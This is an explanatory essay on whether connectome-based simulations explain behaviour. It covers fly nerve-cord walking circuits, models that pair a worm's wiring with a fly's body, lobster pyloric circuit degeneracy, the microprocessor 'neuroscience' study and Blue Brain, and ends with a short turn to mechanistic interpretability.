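Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known untrained connectome model in 2024. It covers the fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections, according to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) by Eon Systems, where Shiu now works. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Incoming pulses push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks towards a resting level of −52 millivolts, and the neuron sends out a pulse whenever the voltage reaches −45. These values are the same for every neuron. Synapse counts set the strength of each connection, and predicted transmitters set its sign.

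*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that a model with all its settings fixed in advance still predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and that experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

Such a model still depends on assumptions about what the connectome omits. The review *Connectomes* points out that errors in the predicted transmitters become errors in the signs of connections, and that the strength of a connection probably doesn't rise in proportion to the number of synapses. It therefore treats these models as more reliable for populations of neurons than for single cells. Feeding may also be easier to model than walking, because a taste signal only has to reach the right motor neurons, whereas walking needs a rhythm that repeats several times a second.

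### Simulating the nerve cord

A fly without a head can still walk if an experimenter stimulates the right neurons, so the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, must be able to drive stepping without the brain. A central pattern generator is a circuit that turns a steady input into a rhythmic output. Physiologists had identified such circuits for the leech's heartbeat and for breathing in mammals, but not for walking in any animal.

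Pugliese and colleagues simulated the neurons that control the front legs in the nerve cord of a male fly. Their network has 4,604 neurons: 1,318 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain, 144 motor neurons, which drive the leg muscles, and 3,142 neurons that connect directly to the motor neurons. The firing rate r of neuron i follows this equation:

τ_i dr_i/dt = [r_i^max tanh((a_i / r_i^max)(I_i + b Σ_j w_ij r_j − θ_i))]₊ − r_i

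The innermost bracket adds any outside stimulation I to the input from other neurons and subtracts the threshold θ. Each w_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if neuron j is inhibitory, and b is one constant for the whole network. The constant a is the neuron's gain, and the tanh function makes the firing rate level off at a maximum, r^max. The outer bracket replaces negative values with zero, and τ is the neuron's time constant.

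The connectome supplies the 3.8 million synapses used to set the weights, but not the gain, threshold, maximum rate or time constant of any neuron, which leaves 18,416 unknown values. The team drew these at random for every run, with averages such as 20 milliseconds for the time constant and 200 pulses per second for the maximum rate. They also made large neurons harder to excite than small ones, as measurements suggest they are, and found this adjustment critical. No neuron in the model can produce a rhythm by itself.

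The team trained nothing, but they chose the ranges for gain and threshold by trying values on a few simple connections until activity passed from one neuron to the next and died away when the input stopped. The ranges are also narrow, with standard deviations between 5% and 10% of the averages before the adjustment for size. Recurring results therefore show robustness to modest variation, not to every value a real cell might have. The team tested a wider range for the time constant. When they moved its average between 10 and 35 milliseconds, the rhythm stayed just as regular and only its speed changed.

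### Which neurons start the rhythm?

The team stimulated each of the 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn, with 16 random draws for each. They scored the motor neurons' activity from 0 (no rhythm) to 1 (a perfectly regular rhythm), based on how closely it matched itself after a delay. They could not score 184 of the descending neurons because the network was always nearly silent or wildly overactive. Another 455 scored zero, and only 37 scored above 0.5.

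The left and right copies of DNg100 had the two highest scores, both about 0.98. Earlier experiments had found that stimulating this type of neuron makes headless flies walk forwards. The simulation thus picked out a known walking neuron from 933 candidates, although the only information about walking built into it was which cells drive the leg muscles.

DNg100 also produced a rhythm in a second network, built from the nerve cord of a female fly. The rhythm persisted despite random errors of up to 10% in the synapse counts, which is about the uncertainty in the connectomes. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 made the simulated rhythm faster, so the team tested this in seven headless flies on a floating ball. They had genetically altered the flies so that light would activate DNg100, a technique called optogenetics. Brighter light made the flies step faster, although the difference between the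 medium and brightest settings was not statistically significant.

The simulated rhythm was about as fast as a real fly's steps, roughly 7 to 15 a second. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the speed depends on the time constant the team chose.

A better test came from DNb08, a type of descending neuron whose function nobody had studied. All four DNb08 neurons had high scores, from 0.80 to 0.96. When the team activated them with light in ten headless flies, the front and middle legs moved rhythmically. The movements resembled the searching motions that insects make when their feet touch nothing, rather than walking, and they occurred more reliably when the team took the ball away. The model had correctly predicted a rhythm, but not the type of movement.

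Two confirmed neuron types are a small sample, and the model had predicted a rhythm for both. Stimulating some of the neurons that scored zero would test its negative predictions.

### From thousands of neurons to three

DNg100 connects to more than 1,400 cells in the nerve cord, too many to find the source of the rhythm by tracing connections. Pugliese and colleagues therefore pruned the simulated network. In each step, a program silenced one neuron, usually a weakly active one, and reran the simulation. If the rhythm score stayed above 0.5, it removed the neuron for good; otherwise it put the neuron back. The program stopped when it could not remove any more neurons without losing the rhythm.

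Of 1,024 runs, 636 (62%) ended with the same three neurons, two excitatory ones called E1 and E2 and an inhibitory one called I1. Their main connections form a loop:

| Connection | Synapses | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DNg100 to E1 | 187 | excites |
| E1 to E2 | 539 | excites |
| E2 to I1 | 71 | excites |
| I1 to E1 | 531 | inhibits |
| I1 to E2 | 172 | inhibits |

DNg100 drives E1, which drives E2, which drives I1. By the time I1 becomes active, E1 and E2 are firing strongly, and I1 shuts them down. I1 then loses its input and falls silent. DNg100 is still exciting E1, so the cycle starts again. In theory, one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron could produce a rhythm if the excitatory one also excited itself, but fly neurons rarely form synapses with themselves. The three-neuron loop also produced a rhythm in a simulation with integrate-and-fire units and the settings of Shiu's model.

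In the female connectome, 70% of the runs ended with four neurons: E1 and E2 again, a different inhibitory neuron (I2), and a third excitatory neuron. Some runs on the male connectome also ended with I2 in place of I1. Silencing E1 or E2 in either full network abolished the rhythm, but silencing I1 or I2 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over. The pruning therefore gives good reason to think that E1 and E2 are essential in the model, but it kept I1 partly by chance.

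The agreement between the two flies is also less independent than it seems. In the female data, E2 and three other neurons are grouped with a lineage of cells that the team treats as inhibitory. The team changed all four to excitatory because a program that predicts transmitters from images of the male had classified them that way with a probability above 0.81. The change may well be right, but the loop as described requires E2 to be excitatory, so an error in E2's sign would undermine the loop in both flies.

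Stronger input to DNg100 made the rhythm faster in the full network but not in the small circuit. The three neurons are therefore a possible source of the rhythm, but other neurons must help control its speed.

### A second study and the missing coordination

The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) reports that Salil Bidaye's group at the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience looked for the same circuit in a different way, by tracing connections into the nerve cord from descending neurons known to control forward walking, backward walking and stopping. The paths converged on five neurons, which recur in every leg's circuit and connect directly to motor neurons.

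One of the five belongs to the three-neuron loop, and two belong to a larger circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found by pruning the network below DNb08. Bidaye called the overlap encouraging, but each study identified neurons that the other did not, and neither group knows exactly why. Tracing direct connections could miss neurons that act through intermediaries. Pruning could remove neurons required for real walking, because its only criterion is a rhythm in some of the motor neurons.

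The studies differ most on coordination between the legs. In the simulation by Pugliese and colleagues, the muscles that swing a leg forwards and backwards were active at consistently different times, as they should be. The left and right legs each had a rhythm, but the two rhythms had no consistent relation to each other. Some muscles that probably matter for walking stayed silent or had no rhythm. Yet real headless flies coordinated their legs when the team stimulated DNg100, so the model is missing something.

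Bidaye's group found that their five-neuron circuit sends signals to neurons that cross the midline and inhibit the circuit on the other side, which could make the legs alternate. Signals from the legs may matter too. *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* explains that each leg sends rhythmic feedback to the nerve cord, which makes it hard to separate the rhythm produced in the cord from the rhythm coming from the legs. Bidaye's group tried to separate them by testing flies that walked on a slippery surface, hung in the air or had lost the ends of their legs. Stimulating DNg100 made the flies step in all these conditions. When the group stimulated two other descending neurons, the flies seemed to need the feedback to coordinate all six legs.

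Pugliese and colleagues included several neurons that link the two sides, but these were not enough to coordinate the sides. The failure was easy to see because the team had not trained the model to walk properly. They are now searching for the neurons that provide this coordination.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a model that does coordinate its legs. It connects a simulated fly body to the connectome of the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. A fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons of any kind. The body runs in a physics program and has 42 actuators that move its six legs, and 148 sensors that measure the angles of its joints and body and how fast those angles are changing.

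Signals travel around a loop with three links:

| Link | How the team set it | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Fly's body sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons | Random mixtures of all the sensor signals | No |
| Worm's sensory neurons to its motor neurons | Synapse counts and transmitter types from the connectome | No |
| Worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs | An artificial neural network, the decoder | Yes |

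The first link does not take into account what the worm's neurons do, so a neuron that detects chemicals in a real worm may receive the angle of a fly's knee. The team trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts a network's weights to raise it. Here the score depended on how closely the simulated legs followed recordings of real walking flies. After training, the joint angles and the coordination between the legs were highly realistic.

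A simple example shows why the wiring can matter so little. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe where a leg is in its step, and the correct push on the leg is equal to y. The worm's network turns them into two motor-neuron signals:

u = 3x + y

v = x − 2y

The decoder can recover the correct push as (u − 3v)/7. A different network would produce different mixtures, and training would find different weights for them. The decoder fails only if the network loses the information about y. Brunton and colleagues compare their model to reservoir computing, in which engineers feed signals into a fixed random network and train only the readout. They argue that a randomly connected network would do the job as well as the worm's.

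Silencing a neuron inside such a model can also mislead. In the example, removing u would make the decoder calculate −3v/7 and push the leg wrongly. But u is necessary in this model only because the decoder learned to use it.

### What the referees said

The journal *eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with an assessment and three reviews. The editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid. The referees accepted the warning against judging a model by its behaviour, but they had several objections to how Brunton and colleagues made the case.

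One criticism was that the team had not run the obvious control, a random network, despite claiming that one would work equally well. The first referee suggested replacing the worm's connectome with a random network, shuffling its connections, or using some other simple dynamical system. This referee also noted that copying a short stretch of walking may be an easy task, in which case success is weak evidence for any model, even one built entirely from biological data.

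Two referees questioned whether the model is meaningless. Worms move by rhythmic bending, so their wiring may contain circuits that generate rhythms, and the decoder may have used one. Rhythmic circuits in different animals can work on similar principles. One referee suspected that the worm's wiring would do much worse at a task such as visual navigation.

This criticism of the word "meaningless" is fair, but the warning still holds. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the worm's neurons to feedback from the stepping legs. Cutting that feedback and looking for a rhythm would test their explanation. Even if the worm's network did supply a rhythm, we could not learn from the realistic walking which neurons generate the rhythm in a fly.

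The third referee asked the hardest question. Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was absurd, but if they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors correctly, how could they have found out whether the model showed anything about how a fly moves? They recommend connecting the brain and body accurately and making predictions that experimenters can test. Accurate connections help make a good model but would not reveal a bad one. Testing predictions can, but only if the predictions depend on the wiring and not just on the trained decoder.

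### Does the fly's own wiring help?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University ran the kind of control the referees wanted, on a different model. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, they turned the fly's brain connectome into a controller called FlyGM. They trained it first to imitate an artificial network that could already move a simulated fly, then improved it by reinforcement learning. It learned to walk, turn and fly.

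Jin and colleagues trained other controllers in the same way. One had the same neurons as FlyGM, each with the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but with the connections shuffled. Another had the same number of neurons and connections, placed entirely at random. A third was an ordinary layered network with more trainable parameters than FlyGM. The table gives the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees:

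| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM, measured connection strengths | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Shuffled connections | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random connections | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

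The team's main comparison, between the first and third rows, is not quite fair because FlyGM had measured synapse counts and signs, whereas all connections in the shuffled and random networks had the same strength. Comparing the second row with the third tests the pattern of connections alone. On the sharp turn, this reduces the fly wiring's lead over the shuffled wiring from about 5.3 degrees to 2.6. The lead is still clear and appears in all four conditions.

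Something in the fly's wiring beyond the number of connections per neuron therefore helps a controller learn, but it is less clear what. Shuffling destroys the symmetry between the two halves of the brain, the short routes from sensory to output neurons, the grouping of neurons into types, and every specific circuit. Any of these might account for the difference. A control that kept the connections between cell types but shuffled the individual cells would narrow down the cause.

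The FlyGM results are also relevant to the claim that a random network could replace the worm's. FlyGM's random version did much worse than the connectome, but the shuffled version learned to walk and turn reasonably well. The model's wiring affects how well it learns, so comparing wirings can be informative even when realistic walking alone is not.

FlyGM is nonetheless a poor guide to how a fly walks. Its wiring map covers the brain but not the nerve cord. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the paper that presented the map, acknowledges that one could reasonably insist that a connectome include both. Flies can step without their brains because the nerve cord produces stepping, and FlyGM replaces the nerve cord with a trained decoder.

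FlyGM handles sensory input much as the worm model does. A trained encoder compresses 1,253 measurements of the body and its surroundings into 32 numbers, and every sensory neuron receives the same 32, whether it belongs to an eye or a leg. Each neuron's state is also 32 numbers instead of one firing rate, and each neuron has its own trainable properties. Jin and colleagues found that neurons of the same class were active at similar times in FlyGM but not in the random network, and they consider the patterns consistent with recordings from flies. They did not test whether particular neurons respond like their counterparts in a real fly.

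### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Its video shows a virtual fly that looks for food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company later explained that it had combined Shiu's brain model, the fly motion-vision model and a published simulation of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain model, reads the activity of a few descending neurons and turns it into commands such as "faster" or "turn left".

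Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs, so the brain model selects the action but doesn't produce the steps. The company chose the links between neurons and commands by hand. It called the visual model's activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour, and said the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

Brunton's team had already started on the worm model and hurried to present it in response, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the motion-vision model, told the magazine that any random network might make the virtual fly walk. He said nobody could check this because Eon had not published the details. Shiu agreed that the model is not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied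 model.

Shiu had helped to write a stricter definition six months earlier, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, whether or not it reproduces their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. The report rates models on how accurately they represent the connections, what share of the neurons they include, and how they treat cell types, learning, chemical modulation and timing. A model counts as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

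Even a model that meets the definition of an emulation may be inaccurate, so Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of how it behaves in a body and responds to controlled disturbances. By this definition, Eon's fly does not emulate walking, because its steps come from controllers trained to copy the movement. Its brain model is a better candidate for emulating feeding and grooming, where predictions Shiu made without a virtual body had already passed experimental tests.

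More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of a connectome that covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find, including a virtual fly that plays a rhythm-based video game. Its maker said the fly could play only the one piece of music it had learned, because it made little use of what it saw. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations did not include a full path from sensation to movement.

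### What makes a walking model informative

A model can show how an animal moves if its success depends on parts that correspond to parts of the animal, so that an experiment on those parts could prove the model wrong. Real wiring does not distinguish the nerve-cord simulation from the worm-fly hybrid, because both use a measured connectome. Training is not decisive either, since the motion-vision model was partly trained and still made predictions about named cells that physiologists could check.

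The simulation by Pugliese and colleagues had no component trained to walk between the wiring and the motor neurons. Its rhythm therefore had to come from the connections and the assumed cell properties, and the legs' failure to coordinate suggested that something was missing from the circuit. A decoder trained on films of walking flies would probably have coordinated the legs, and nobody would have known about the gap.

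This suggests an answer to the third referee. Someone could build a fly model with correct sensors, the fly's own wiring and a trained decoder, then silence a type of neuron in it without retraining and compare the effect with the same experiment in a fly. They could then repeat the test on versions with shuffled wiring. If those versions predicted the effects equally well, the wiring would not be responsible for the model's success. This test wouldn't work on the worm model, because silencing a worm's neuron doesn't correspond to any experiment on a fly.

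*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* extends the approach of the nerve-cord simulation by running the wiring of the brain and nerve cord together, without fitting anything. It records where the model reproduces known biology and where it fails. A fly is well suited to this comparison because physiologists already know what many of its cell types do.

Pugliese and colleagues have not yet run the most important test of their circuit. Activating DNb08 confirmed that it can start a rhythm, but many circuits downstream of it could have produced that rhythm. The model predicts that silencing E1 or E2 will stop the rhythmic leg movements that DNg100 drives, while silencing I1 alone will not. To test this, experimenters need new fly lines in which they can control these neurons separately. They would also have to record from the cells, because a neuron that generates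 bursts by itself could drive the legs without the loop.

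## Is knowing every component enough?

Even models built on real wiring rely on guesses about the cells, and measuring everything would not necessarily show how such a circuit works. Physiologists have found that the components of the same circuit can have quite different values in different crabs and lobsters. Two researchers who studied a computer chip as if it were a brain failed to discover how it computes, although they had complete data on every part.

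### One rhythm from many circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. In each cycle, the pyloric dilator (PD) neurons fire a burst of pulses, then the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron does, then the pyloric (PY) neurons.

A pacemaker neuron, AB, and the PD neurons directly electrically connected to it set the rhythm together. While these cells fire, they inhibit LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP and PY rebound and fire bursts, with LP firing first because it recovers sooner.

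Physiologists know which of these cells connect. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the cells and synapses have to be set for the rhythm to work. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons, one for AB and PD together (the pacemaker), one for LP and one for PY. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own mixture of ion channels, giving 150 combinations. The maximum sodium conductance, which measures how easily sodium can flow into the cell, was four times as high in one version of the pacemaker as in another.

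The model has seven synapses. Four had five possible strengths, and the three onto PY had six, ranging from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to more or less dictate the receiving cell's voltage. The number of circuits is therefore:

150 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them. About 4 million (20%) produced the three bursts in the right order. The team then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total), every measure was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

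All 150 combinations of cells appeared among these successful circuits. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits and is also weak in real animals. Even among 633 circuits that differed from one example by less than 10% on all 15 measures, most synapses still varied over the whole range.

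Differently built systems can do the same thing, which biologists call degeneracy. This is a case of underdetermination, because even a perfect recording of the rhythm would be consistent with many different circuits. But almost 98% of the circuits failed, so the values have to suit one another.

The simulations show the range of circuits that could work, but real animals may use only part of it. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether real circuits vary as widely as the model allows. Prinz and colleagues noted that many of their circuits might fail if they had to respond properly to the chemicals that adjust the rhythm in an animal. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that conductances and the activity of ion-channel genes differ two- to sixfold between animals, even in the same identified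 neuron. Real animals therefore do vary, but much less than the synapse strengths in the model.

Heating the crabs' neurons exposes differences that are hidden in their normal activity. According to Marder, the rhythm speeds up between 7°C and 23°C but keeps the same pattern in virtually all the crabs studied. At higher temperatures it becomes irregular and then fails. It breaks down differently in each animal, as one would expect if their conductances differ. The temperature at which it fails also depends on the animal's history. In 2006 and 2016 the rhythm had stopped by 31°C, but in 2012 and 2021, when the ocean had been warmer, it was still robust at that temperature.

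### Why an average circuit can fail

Modellers often measure different properties in different animals, then build a model from the averages. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002), the averaged model behaves unlike any of the neurons used to build it.

The team simulated 2,000 neurons with random values for five conductances and found 164 that fired one pulse per burst. A neuron needs enough sodium current to start a second pulse and enough potassium current to reset the voltage after the first. A one-pulse neuron can therefore have high sodium or high potassium conductance, but rarely both.

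Suppose, for simplicity, that a neuron fires extra pulses whenever its sodium conductance is above 150 and its potassium conductance is above 30. These limits are invented, but the values for the two neurons below come from the study, in millisiemens per square centimetre:

| | Sodium | Potassium | Pulses per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 400 | 20 | One |
| Neuron B | 50 | 100 | One |
| Average of A and B | 225 | 60 | Several |

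Each neuron is below one of the limits, but their average is above both. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged all 164 neurons, the resulting model fired three pulses per burst. Of 500 models with values scattered close to the average, only 28% fired a single pulse.

Averaging sometimes works. In the same study, averaging the neurons that fired several pulses gave a model that fired the right number of pulses. Averaging fails when the working combinations of properties lie in a curved region whose middle is empty, and a modeller can't see this from the separate average and standard deviation of each property. The remedy is to measure several properties in the same animal, as Goaillard and colleagues (2009) did in the crab's pyloric circuit.

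Even measuring synapse strengths and activity in the same individuals may not be enough. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* describes a model of the leech's heartbeat circuit that had such measurements but failed to reproduce the recorded activity. This may be because the model depends on the relative strengths of its inputs, so a small error in one measurement can unbalance the whole circuit.

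This matters for models based on connectomes, which typically combine the wiring of one animal with cell properties measured in others. If the properties must suit the wiring, a model built from accurate measurements of both can still fail to work. Drawing the unknown values at random many times, as in the fly walking-circuit simulation, avoids relying on a single average, but the combinations that work may be rare or outside the chosen range.

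### A chip with nothing left to measure

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided the problem of missing data by studying the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is an electrical switch, and all those on the chip are the same physical type. A simulation built from the map of the connections gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment.

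Engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts needed to carry it out. An instruction to add two numbers, for example, sends the numbers from small stores called registers to an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to a description like this.

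The researchers treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation ran the first ten seconds of each game without a player, long enough for the game to start and produce pictures.

To imitate brain damage, the researchers disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" state, then checked whether each game drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while disabling any of the rest made no difference. Each of the 186 helps to carry out a simple operation that only one game needed while starting. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that some of them are specialised for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders.

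Jonas and Kording also lost most of the information that damage can provide, because they recorded only whether a picture appeared. A broken adder and a broken register could therefore look the same. In the multiplying boxes, the particular wrong answers helped identify the broken part.

They also tried methods that don't involve damage:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
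| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "cell types" | There is one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Relating each transistor's switching to screen brightness | Some transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | They are by-products of the computation |
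| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences between parts | It missed others, such as the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the memory read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they don't reveal how the chip processes information |

Several of these findings were correct. For example, the sorting method picked out transistors that store a state, and the six patterns could be traced to the clock that coordinates the whole chip. But none of the methods produced the idea of an adder, and Jonas and Kording could recognise which findings were important only because they already knew how the chip worked.

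*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already made the same point with an imaginary example. A neuropsychologist examines computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with a faulty display have damage to the video card. She has located a function without learning how the card performs it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the chip study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

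### Would better experiments have worked?

A common objection is that a chip is too unlike a brain for the test to be fair. In The Economist's article *Through a glass, darkly*, the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux points out that the 6502 works through its instructions one after another, while a brain does many things at once. Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and free of noise, and an experimenter can manipulate any part of it. However, a particular method doesn't necessarily work better on a simpler system. Averaging over a region may be informative where neighbouring cells do similar work, but useless on a chip where neighbouring transistors don't.

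Damage also affects brains and chips differently. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* compares the chip study with an experiment on zebrafish larvae, in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons. The fish usually swam differently instead of stopping, and destroying one area thought to be important for swimming made them swim more often. Such graded changes may reveal more than whether a game starts or crashes.

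Benster also suggests an experiment that Jonas and Kording didn't try. A researcher could set the inputs to a few transistors, read the output and identify the logic gate they form, then do the same with groups of gates. This might well work on the chip, but nobody knows in advance which neurons in a brain form a module, or whether brains have modules of this kind.

Disabling parts in combination can correct some mistakes that come from disabling them one at a time. Suppose the score in a game is 100 points as long as either of two neurons works, and zero if both fail. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, so both seem useless. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, adds the neurons back in every order and averages what each one contributes. Whichever neuron comes first contributes 100 and the other nothing, so each averages 50.

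Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, estimated this value in a small network that had learned to play Space Invaders. When they silenced one neuron with all its 11 connections, the score hardly changed. But cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. Silencing parts in many combinations showed that this neuron was the most influential in the network. They still had to examine its connections to find out what it did, which led them to a pair of neurons that inhibit themselves and each other.

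Better-chosen behaviours would also help. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If the chip only added numbers, damage to the adder would have a distinctive effect. Jonas and Kording accept this, but say it is very hard to find behaviour that uses only one function of a brain. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers should analyse a behaviour closely and form hypotheses about its component processes before looking for the neurons responsible.

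A hypothesis makes the search much easier. Someone who suspects that the chip adds binary numbers can look for a circuit with two inputs and two outputs, a sum and a carry. The sum should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the carry should be 1 only when both are. There are four input combinations to test. Without the hypothesis, they would have no reason to pick out those few voltages from the thousands on the chip.

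The study is therefore strong evidence that complete data alone don't explain a system. It is weaker evidence against neuroscience's methods, because Jonas and Kording deliberately used them without the hypotheses and carefully chosen tasks that good experimenters rely on.

### Simulating a piece of cortex

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in Switzerland in 2005, tried to assemble comparable detail for part of a mammal's brain. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, from a region that handles touch. The simulation had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

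The team had measured the shapes and electrical responses of a sample of cells and sorted them into 207 types. They had no wiring diagram of the tissue, and nobody had measured the synapses between most pairs of cell types, so they used rules to fill these gaps. A program placed copies of the reconstructed cells in the simulated tissue, found where their branches came close together, and kept enough of these contacts to match measured densities and the typical number of synapses per connection. Other rules extended the properties of the few well-studied synapses to the rest.

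The simulation reproduced a range of experiments without being tuned to them. Its activity switched between synchronised and unsynchronised states as the simulated calcium level changed. These results suggest that the rules captured much about the tissue. But many different wirings might pass the same tests, as many different pyloric circuits did.

Defenders value such a model because it brings scattered measurements together, shows which ones are missing and allows experiments that are impossible in living tissue. Critics object that it was not built to test an idea about what the cortex computes. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project, a larger European programme that Markram had helped to launch, partly because they thought its approach was too narrow. A referee of the worm-fly model by Brunton and colleagues called Blue Brain a failure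 and a warning against assuming that more detail brings more insight. Blue Brain produced a working simulation and useful data, so that verdict is too sweeping, but it is fair if the aim was to explain how the cortex works.

### What a simulation leaves out

The simulated chip shows more clearly that reproducing a system's behaviour is different from explaining it, because nothing in the simulation is uncertain. Its variables correspond to real transistors and wires, so it meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement for a mechanistic model. It also predicts what happens when any transistor fails. But someone could run it for years without learning that the chip contains an adder.

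A mechanist can reply that the adder is part of the mechanism's organisation. The simulation includes this organisation, since its transistors form an adder whether or not anyone notices, but the simulation alone does not identify the adder. To explain how the chip adds, we have to identify which transistors work together and what they do as a group.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) requires a reverse-engineered description to be much shorter than the system, which rules out storing a simulation of the whole system. The description must also allow someone to change the system's behaviour with small interventions. An engineer with such a description who wants to change how the chip adds can go straight to the adder, while someone with only the simulation would have to experiment, with more than six million pairs of transistors to try.

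Abstraction shortens the description by leaving out differences that don't affect the answer. In the pyloric circuit, LP usually fires before PY because the pacemaker inhibits LP mainly through a fast synapse and PY mainly through a slow one, so LP recovers first. This explanation covers many circuits with different conductances, and we can test it by changing the synapses. In two of the simulated circuits, LP had the stronger slow synapse and PY had the stronger fast one, and PY fired first.

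An abstract description can also contain numbers. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* replaces a neuron's many conductances with a few quantities that summarise their effects on different timescales. Neurons with very different mixtures of channels can share the same values and behave alike, so a modeller can describe what they have in common without averaging their conductances.

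Which details to leave out depends on the question. The relative speed of the synapses helps explain why LP fires before PY in crabs generally. But to predict the temperature at which a particular crab will lose its rhythm, a physiologist would need to know that animal's conductances and how each type of channel responds to heat.

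## What is left to explain when the system is itself a trained network?

A neuroscientist who simulates a fly's nerve cord has to guess thousands of cell properties, but someone who studies a trained AI system doesn't have to guess any. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, so the obstacle to understanding it is its complexity. Researchers can also alter any part as precisely and as often as they like. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it a paradox that researchers know everything about the network's arithmetic and still don't know how it solves its task. Jonas and Kording were in much the same position with their computer chip, except that engineers had designed the chip and already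 knew how it worked, whereas nobody designs the computation that training produces.

A higher-level description is still missing, and mechanistic interpretability research tries to supply it. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define this field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They trace the idea to the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, whose definition of a mechanism is close to the one neuroscientists use.

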